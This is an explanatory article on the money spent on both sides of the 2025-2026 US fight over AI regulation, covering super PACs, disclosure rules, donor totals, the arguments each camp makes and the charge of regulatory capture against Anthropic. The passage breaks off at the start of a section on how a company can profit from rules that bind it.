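# Money on both sides of the fight over AI regulation: who pays, what they stand to gain, and how far to discount them

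## What does it mean to say that both sides have a financial interest?

Since 2025, wealthy donors have paid for two opposing political campaigns over AI regulation in the United States. The opponents of AI rules want either no binding regulation or a light federal standard that would override state laws. Their largest group is Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose donors include the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The supporters of AI rules want binding regulation, and their largest group is Public First, whose donors include Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI.

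Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That total counts OpenAI and Anthropic together, as members of one industry with "a clear interest in determining how AI is regulated".

Many observers argue that because both camps have a financial interest, the two interests cancel and a listener may as well ignore the money. This symmetry claim depends heavily on the word "interest", which can mean what somebody has spent or what they stand to gain. The two can easily differ, since a donor can spend heavily on a cause that would leave the donor poorer. A stake here means the money that a person or group would gain or lose if a given rule passed. Donations leave at least partial records, but nobody files a record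 of a stake, so anyone who wants to know its size has to estimate it.

### How the money gets in

Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* lifted a ban on independent election spending by corporations and unions, and a lower court's decision in *SpeechNow.org* allowed unlimited contributions to fund such spending (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, defines an independent expenditure in *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* as spending that expressly urges the election or defeat of a named federal candidate and is not arranged with the candidate, the campaign or a party. An ordinary political action committee may give a candidate $5,000 per election, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. A super PAC gives candidates no money, but it may spend as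 much as it can raise on its own advertisements.

In return, a super PAC must name its donors. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, political committees file monthly or quarterly reports that itemise everyone who gave more than $200. Spending is disclosed much faster. A committee that spends $10,000 or more on an election must tell the FEC within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before the vote the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. The public can therefore learn what an advertisement cost within a day or two of its broadcast but wait weeks to learn who paid for it. In 2026, the last regular report before the November 3 election covered money received up to October 14, so a cheque that arrived on October 15 could stay off the public record until early December. These rules apply only to federal elections. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood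 money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides of the AI dispute also spent in state elections, where each state sets its own rules.

A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that can campaign freely on policy and, within limits, on elections. When it pays for an independent expenditure, it faces the same two deadlines and thresholds as a super PAC, under the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* and the matching 24-hour rule. But it generally names only the donors who gave for that electoral purpose, and few donors put such a purpose in writing. It doesn't have to report an advertisement to the FEC if the ad praises or attacks a bill without mentioning a candidate. A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as its donor but not the people who funded the nonprofit. This is the usual route for dark money,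 meaning political spending whose original source stays hidden.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and companies that employ their own lobbyists, to register and to report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Each report lists the client, the bills and subjects, the chambers and agencies contacted, and an estimate of the cost. It does not have to state which side the client took, so two companies that lobbied for opposite outcomes on the same bill can file reports that look alike.

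Grants to think tanks have the least complete public record. Most think tanks are charities, and the public copy of a charity's tax return generally omits its donors' names. Private foundations must list the grants they make, so readers can, with some effort, trace philanthropic money through the foundations' returns. A company that gives directly to a think tank has no such duty. Foundation returns can also appear long after the grant. With the usual extension, a foundation that makes a grant in January 2026 can wait until November 2027 to file the return that lists it.

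Enforcement is weaker than the rules suggest. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) lists cases in which, on its account, the system lets corporations and billionaires hide behind "straw" donors, who pass on somebody else's money under their own names, and lets super PACs buy advertisements without promptly reporting the spending. Campaign Legal Center litigates for stricter rules, so the list is in effect one side's argument. Still, the straw-donor problem is serious because it undermines the one channel where the law requires names.

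### What the two camps are fighting over

The current dispute began with an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Senate removed the moratorium in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

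In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI systems) to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. New York followed in December with a similar law, the RAISE Act. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for a proposal for a federal framework that Congress could enact in their place.

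Congress has since produced several drafts but no law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. By then Illinois legislators had passed their own frontier safety bill, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. On July 23 the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would impose risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting in tiers based on developer size, and set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic-risk reporting, according to the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan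 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement on Capitol Releases. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a tougher text. They wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models and, again, an override of state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By the end of the month, talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce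 Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

Democrats won both chambers in the election, so they will write the next draft. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, published a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) had asked both candidates for a "day-one plan", proposed a select committee on AI, and suggested that Congress consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves without human direction. By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to move quickly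 in the new Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Bills will lapse if they have not passed when that Congress convenes in January 2027.

This history makes "for or against regulation" a poor description of anyone's stake. Nearly every federal draft of 2026 combined new duties with some preemption of state law. An AI company might gain from a bill that replaced the California and New York laws with something lighter, and lose from one that replaced them with audits and federal power to block its products, though newspapers would call both bills AI regulation. Some proposals would also restrict companies in both camps. A ban on recursive self-improvement, for example, would bind Anthropic as much as OpenAI.

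### The model both camps copied

The method came from the cryptocurrency industry. In the 2024 elections its super PAC, Fairshake, whose largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz, spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped defeat Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. Fairshake spent about $40 million against Brown. Most of the advertisements never mentioned cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about.

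They did not need to, because the audience that mattered was other politicians. In this model, donors first build a fund so large that everyone in Congress hears of it. The fund then spends overwhelming sums against a few opponents, so that every other legislator has to consider that they could be next. Much of the fund's influence therefore comes from money it never spends. Finally, it spends modestly on friendly candidates in safe seats, who will almost certainly win and will remember the help.

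The effect of this strategy is harder to judge than its imitators assume. Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Trump carried comfortably, and Porter faced a better-funded rival in Adam Schiff, so both might have lost anyway. A high win rate among candidates in safe seats is not evidence that the fund's spending persuades voters. But the fund's reputation alone can deter legislators, even without proof that its spending changes results.

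Leading the Future adopted Fairshake's model and some of its people. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and others had put $50 million into the new super PAC by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, present the network as a "counterforce" to what they say is a campaign to slow AI down and deprive American workers of its benefits. Public First also presents itself as a response, in its case to Leading the Future.

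The spending in 2026 follows Fairshake's pattern. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked it through federal records, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose a single House candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Anthropic, the other side's largest corporate donor, restricted its contribution to policy education, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). That limits what the gift itself can buy, though a restricted gift can free a group's other money for other uses.

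### Four claims in one

The symmetry claim sounds like a single observation. It is really four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Both sides have financial interests.
2. Those interests are of similar size.
3. They are equally visible to the public.
4. Because they are opposed, they cancel.

The first claim is easy to establish, because it takes only one interested donor on each side, and almost anyone who works in AI, invests in it or sells to it has something to gain or lose from a rule. The second requires estimates of what each side would gain or lose. The third depends on which of the channels above each side uses. The fourth is ambiguous. "Cancel" may mean that one side's advertisements offset the other's in a vote, or that a listener who hears two biased parties ends up with an unbiased view, and either could be true without the other.

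Suppose a town council is to vote on a rule that would make the local quarry pay an outside inspector to check every blast. The rule would cost the quarry's owner $2 million a year and earn the inspector $40,000. Both have a financial interest, so the first claim is true. The owner's interest is fifty times the size of the inspector's, so the second is false. The third is also false, because the owner pays for leaflets from a group named Neighbours for Local Jobs, which lists no donors, while the inspector speaks at the council meeting under her own name.

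The fourth also fails, and it would fail even if the inspector stood to earn $2 million and the owner had signed every leaflet. The owner tells the council that the blasts are harmless, and the inspector tells it that they crack foundations. If the council dismisses both accounts as biased, it still does not know whether the foundations are cracking. And if both men would rather have the town pay the inspector's fees than have the quarry pay them, their interests align on that point, and the person with the most reason to object is a taxpayer who is not at the meeting.

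## Who has paid to oppose AI rules, and what do they want?

The Leading the Future network, the largest group opposing AI rules, had reported roughly $76 million in gifts by the end of March 2026. About $75 million of that came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna, either personally or through Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. Meta has set aside nearly as much for its own committees in state politics. A third operation, close to the White House, does not name its donors.

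### One network, two parties

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 million network that would support friendly Democrats and Republicans and share the outlook of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) quotes the launch press release, which promised "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". But the main donors that the news site NOTUS lists for 2025 include only one AI company, Perplexity. The rest are investors and Brockman. OpenAI is not among them, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the launch followed talks between Collin McCune, who heads government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who had earlier helped to start Fairshake.

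The network's two leaders come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and founded the digital strategy firm Targeted Victory. Josh Vlasto worked for Chuck Schumer and then for Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. Leading the Future raises the money and passes much of it to two other committees, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones.

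This lets the network tell different voters opposite things. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns about midterm candidates. A Think Big ad supporting Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, said he "fought back against MAGA". An ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom American Mission supported, called him a "MAGA warrior". Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that the network had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by mid-October.

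These candidates share the network's position on AI, or at least don't oppose it. American Mission spent $260,000 in May 2026 to support Jay Obernolte, who a month later circulated the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an activist tracker that compiles public filings. Obernolte had argued for a single national standard well before then, so the group probably backed him because of that view. Of the $26.3 million the tracker had recorded by June 22, the network spent about $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, far more than it spent supporting any candidate.

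The network's third arm is a nonprofit, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it planned to spend millions of dollars on issue ads favouring federal rather than state regulation. It is a 501(c)(4), and the only large donation to it on the public record is $5 million from Leading the Future. NOTUS explains that such a group can discuss a candidate's record on AI without filing itemised election reports if it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", although separate rules cover broadcast ads shortly before an election. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states and left Build American AI to support them through "paid awareness campaigns". No filing gives the cost of those campaigns. The nonprofit has also drawn criticism for paid influencers and fake social media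 accounts.

### Money announced and money filed

In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. Later filings showed only about $51 million raised. NOTUS found that the main super PAC had raised $50.3 million. Think Big had another $500,000 from the technology investor Ron Conway, and American Mission had $250,000 from the company of Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded Palantir. The total excludes the $5 million that Leading the Future gave to each of these two committees, because that money is already counted in its own receipts.

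Andreessen Horowitz's next gift is just as easy to count twice. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March, lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, $12.5 million under Horowitz's name and $12.5 million under Andreessen's. All three lines describe one $25 million gift, because election law attributes a partnership's contribution to its partners as well as to the partnership. Adding them would give $50 million. The summary page shows $25 million in contributions for the quarter, plus $225,222 in bank interest.

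The gifts on file up to the end of March 2026, counted once each, are these:

| Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm | $50 million | Leading the Future, half in 2025 and half in early 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future, in 2025 |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | Think Big |
| Joe Lonsdale's company | $250,000 | American Mission |

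That leaves about $300,000 from all other donors combined to the main super PAC. In April, the activist tracker listed a much higher total, more than $95 million. The super PAC's receipts come to $75.5 million, but by April it had transferred $20 million to its two sister committees, so the tracker may have counted that money twice.

The network's own claim had meanwhile grown to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Unpaid promises could explain part of the $74 million gap between the announcement and the filings. The Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz had each paid $25 million by January, and second instalments of the same size would account for $50 million of the gap.

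The network claimed to have $70 million in hand, while its federal committees together reported $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Pledges cannot explain this gap, because the network said it already had the money. If the claim was true, about $20 million was in accounts that do not report to the FEC. Build American AI is the obvious place to look for it.

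Later spending fits the smaller total. The network had spent $26.3 million on candidates by June 22, and by October 26 it had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left, according to figures that Bot Mutiny relays. Adding the $5 million for Build American AI and $3 million for a state committee in Florida brings the total to about $76 million. This omits overheads and some late primary spending, but it makes a large hidden reserve in the federal committees unlikely. Little new money seems to have arrived in the spring. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future began April with $51.1 million, gave $20 million to its sister committees and ended June with $31.5 million.

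The $140 million figure may be accurate, but nobody outside the network can check it, so $76 million is the safer figure to compare with the other side.

### The second Brockman gift

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, and in February 2026 it told The New York Times to expect the second half in the first quarter, but the money never came. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff in June that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public at the end of September.

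Curi attributes the decision partly to a revolt by OpenAI employees, who had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Some of them later pooled money for a rival super PAC. Brockman replied that he had given in a personal capacity and did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. Ten days before his message to staff, OpenAI said in a published post, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views".

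Those replies deserve some weight. The filings do not list OpenAI as a donor, and a company cannot stop its president from spending his own money. But Brockman has told Wired that his political giving serves OpenAI's mission, and Lehane advised him on it. So although the money was Brockman's own, "personal capacity" is a less accurate description of its purpose.

Now that he has withdrawn, the network depends mainly on one venture capital firm and its two founders, who supply about two-thirds of its disclosed money.

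### Meta's committees and the White House's allies

Meta has mostly stayed out of the federal contest and concentrated on the states, where legislators have passed most of the AI laws that companies object to. The activist tracker lists four Meta committees. Forge the Future works in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. The other two have much more money, with $45 million for American Tech Excellence and $20 million for META California (Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California). Meta and Google also support another super PAC focused on California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

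By June 22 Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, and the two large ones were dormant. Their $65 million was still more than Leading the Future held at the end of March. Unspent money can influence politicians, as Fairshake's did, and targeting a state legislator costs less than targeting a member of Congress. In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow reported buying mailers, digital ads and voter contact across four races in instalments of $47,000 to $66,000, sums that few candidates for a state legislature could ignore.

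Innovation Council Action is the newest of the groups. According to Axios's April report, it has David Sacks's backing and planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, then use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. Its loyalties are narrower than those of Leading the Future, an older network. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House had disliked Leading the Future from the start. Because Innovation Council Action's scores would be based on support for Trump's agenda, it is unlikely to give much money to Democrats.

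Innovation Council Action is also a 501(c)(4), so outsiders cannot check any budget that it announces against a list of donors.

### Lobbyists in Washington and Brussels

Money also goes to lobbying. Meta's quarterly reports for 2025 add up to about $26 million in federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Andreessen Horowitz also has its own lobbyists in Washington. These totals are poor evidence of how much anyone spent to oppose AI rules, because each company reports one figure for all its lobbying. Meta is much larger than the other two companies and also lobbies on privacy, children's safety, competition and tax. Anthropic spent part of its $3 million lobbying in favour of rules.

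In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign for limits on corporate lobbying, added up the lobbying costs that companies declare in an EU register. They found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year, up by a third from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. A month later, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. Large technology companies had asked for a delay, but so had several governments, and the technical standards needed for compliance were late. The lobbying may have contributed to the proposal, but the spending figures don't measure its influence.

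### The case against the rules

Opponents of AI rules were already making most of their arguments by 2024, when California's legislature took up SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed it. Some opponents warned start-up founders that the bill could send them to prison. The closest provision was a perjury penalty for false statements to the state about safety, which legislators removed. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

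Four arguments from that campaign are still in use. People can test the first two, about conflicting laws and small firms, without trusting anyone. The other two, about China and speculative harms, rest on forecasts, so it matters more who is making them.

**Conflicting state laws.** According to Stan, the industry wants one national framework because 50 different regimes would slow development. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) describes the same complaint about a growing patchwork of state rules. The strongest version of this argument is about democracy as well as cost. A developer that sells one model everywhere can't easily build a separate version for each state, so it tends to follow the strictest rule in force, and California's legislature ends up setting policy for Texans, who can't vote there. A single product also couldn't obey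 both laws if one state told developers to keep users' conversations for auditors and another told them to delete the same records.

Readers can judge this argument regardless of who pays for it, because they can check whether the statutes conflict. The frontier safety laws mostly don't conflict so far, since New York modelled the final RAISE Act closely on California's SB 53.

But the patchwork argument only supports having one federal rule, and a strict law would end the patchwork as thoroughly as a light one. The 2025 moratorium that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported offered no federal standard. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking states' ability to enforce AI laws. Moffatt and Vlasto reply that they want a framework that creates jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". Leading the Future adds that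 any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition. It is right about the Senate, but the need for a coalition doesn't determine what its members should agree to.

Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. If a rule costs $500,000 a year in lawyers and paperwork, that is 5% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.005% for one that earns $10 billion. The large company may even welcome the rule. Andreessen Horowitz has an obvious motive to make this point because it invests in start-ups, but the arithmetic is correct whoever makes the argument.

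Whether this argument counts against a particular law depends on whom the law covers. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act sets its requirements in tiers by size. A start-up with ten employees would have few or no duties under either. The argument is stronger when it concerns indirect effects. Many small firms build their products on models that large developers release for anyone to download and modify. If a law made developers liable for what strangers did with those models, some would stop releasing them, and firms the law doesn't cover would lose the models they build on. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, but it is much weaker against a law that requires only published safety plans and incident reports.

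**Competition with China.** The donors present themselves as keeping the United States from losing the AI race, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The reasoning has three steps:

1. Rules would slow American developers by a meaningful amount.
2. They would not slow Chinese developers equally.
3. The lost lead would do more harm than the rules prevent.

The concern is reasonable, since an advantage in AI could bring military and economic power, and American law doesn't bind laboratories in China. But whether the first step holds depends heavily on the rule. Publishing a safety plan costs a frontier developer almost nothing compared with training a model, whereas a ban on recursive self-improvement could delay it by years. The second step is open to question because China has required security assessments of many public generative AI services since 2023.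 Nobody has measured either quantity in the third step.

Developers know best how much a rule would slow them down, but they also have the most to gain if legislators believe it would slow them a lot. So who pays for this argument matters a great deal. The argument may still be right, but a legislator who accepts it on the industry's word is relying on an interested party's estimate.

**Speculative harms.** Moffatt and Vlasto warn lawmakers not to be "distracted by demagoguery". The more careful version of this complaint is that governments should wait until they know what they are regulating. Otherwise, legislators would be writing rules for disasters that have not happened, with tests researchers have not validated. Those rules would be hard to remove if they proved useless, and the medicines and productivity they delayed would be a real loss. Fraud, negligence and discrimination are already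 illegal, with or without AI.

Opponents of AI rules apply the word "speculative" to some harms that have already happened. Advocacy groups listed two of these, deepfakes and harms to children, in an April letter urging Democrats to reject Leading the Future's support. The word fits extinction better, though some of the warnings about extinction come from people who build the systems, as Curi notes. A small chance of an enormous loss can also justify some expense before the evidence is complete, as it does with home insurance.

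Uncertainty is a good reason for legislators to avoid detailed technical mandates they may regret, no matter who pays to make that argument. It is a much weaker reason to reject incident reporting or outside audits, because those are ways to gather the evidence that opponents say is missing.

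## Who has paid to support AI rules, and could they profit from them?

The largest known donor to the campaign for AI rules is Anthropic, which has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with three super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other employees have added about $3 million of their own. A company that sells AI would seem to have little reason to pay for rules on AI, so critics suspect that Anthropic expects the rules to hurt its rivals more. The state laws it has supported are little evidence of this, but the limits it wants on Chinese developers and a federal bill it drafted in 2026 are stronger evidence.

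### The Public First network

Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.* relayed a New York Times report that opponents of Leading the Future, then three months old, had been discussing how to counter it and hoped to raise about $50 million. They were AI safety activists, Anthropic employees and donors loosely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good.

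The group became Public First. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, lead it. Its central organization is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). Carson runs Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC for Democratic candidates, and Stewart runs Defending Our Values, a super PAC for Republicans. A third super PAC, also named Public First, can help either party. In July 2026 Public First Action added a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

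The network wants frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk and wants targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It supports export controls on AI chips and opposes preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", according to the list of shared priorities that Anthropic (2026) published with its first gift.

By the end of June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so most of the money would have come from other donors. But Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on a site that tracks political money, describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell who gave most of the money because the nonprofit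 doesn't name its donors. Its $80 million figure deserves the same caution as Leading the Future's $140 million.

A lower figure, at least $63 million raised by the network, is easier to defend. Anthropic has given $40 million on the condition that none of it goes to elections, and Citation Needed counts $23.3 million of election spending by the network's super PACs. If Public First Action has kept to the condition, that $23.3 million must have come from other donors. By comparison, Leading the Future's network had reported about $76 million by March.

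These are the largest gifts with a name attached, according to Anthropic's announcements and the filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*:

| Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action, in two equal gifts |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First super PAC |
| Five other Anthropic employees | $2.15 million | Public First super PAC |
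| Michael Cohen, University of California | $500,000 | Public First super PAC |
| Kate Woolverton, Google DeepMind | $250,000 | Public First super PAC |

Anthropic's employees supplied nearly two-thirds of what the Public First super PAC had raised by the end of September. Cohen, a donor who researches AI policy at Berkeley, doesn't work for an AI company. He told Transformer that he donated in order to "counteract" the AI industry's political spending (*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*).

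### What Anthropic's gifts may pay for

Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026, and did not mention elections. Transformer later described the gift as barred from influencing federal elections, which would have allowed its use in state races. On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said the group may not use either gift "to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office".

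That leaves polling, lobbying and advertising about policy. It's less clear whether the money could pay for an ad that praises a legislator's record on AI a month before an election but doesn't ask anyone to vote. Election law often treats such an ad as issue advocacy, but it could easily influence the result, so Anthropic's condition, read strictly, would forbid it. Only Anthropic and Public First Action can check which reading the group follows.

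The ban also means other donors pay for the network's election work. Transformer calculated that the nonprofit had passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it had not named.

Amodei's $1 million, which he gave directly to a super PAC in May, has no such restriction. His gift, like Brockman's, is hard to treat as purely personal. But the Brockmans gave 25 times as much, and Anthropic openly supports the cause Amodei funded, whereas OpenAI has distanced itself from Leading the Future.

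### Unions, tech workers and a foundation

Guardrails Alliance is a separate super PAC funded by tech employees, labour unions and parents. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026. It had about $5 million and hoped to reach $15 million, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026). Its backers include two educators' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*). Employees of OpenAI also back it.

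Guardrails Alliance mostly attacks candidates who accept the AI industry's help. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October the group put $1.2 million into ads against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported.

Unions have a financial interest too, because AI could replace some of their members. But that interest has little to do with the rules in the frontier safety bills. A teachers' union, for example, could gain a lot from a law that limited AI in classrooms but would gain almost nothing from one that made Google report safety incidents.

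Coefficient Giving funded AI policy work years before either camp had a super PAC. Known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, it mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation for work on AI and biological risks. It also funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

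Most of that money pays for research and training, so counting all of it as spending in support of AI rules would overstate the supporters' total. It can still influence policy, because a congressional office with a Horizon fellow has an AI adviser whose salary it doesn't have to pay.

The funder also has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties mean that Coefficient Giving and Anthropic are not two independent voices when they agree, though the ties don't make a Georgetown researcher Anthropic's agent.

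### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote in a post that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he had his own reasons to worry about start-ups.

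Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic sells its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by damaging them. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor, also defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

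Amodei's answer covers the start-ups that buy models. A much smaller number build them, and a cheap competitor to Claude would cost Anthropic revenue.

The charge returned in September 2026, this time from several critics. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, compared AI companies to the airlines that once controlled their own regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 40 years the board never let a new airline into the main national routes. Erickson also told the companies to stop pretending that they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", a line that The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) used as its summary.

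James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle (2026) in an interview for *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." In early October, Lowe Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating.

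Not all of these critics oppose regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no rules, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah and Erickson both fear capture but disagree about how to respond. If companies tend to corrupt the rules they help to write, lawmakers could write fewer rules or keep the companies out of the drafting.

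### How a company can profit from a rule that binds it

Lewis was describing what economists call raising rivals' costs. A rule that costs a company money can still raise its profits if it costs a competitor more.

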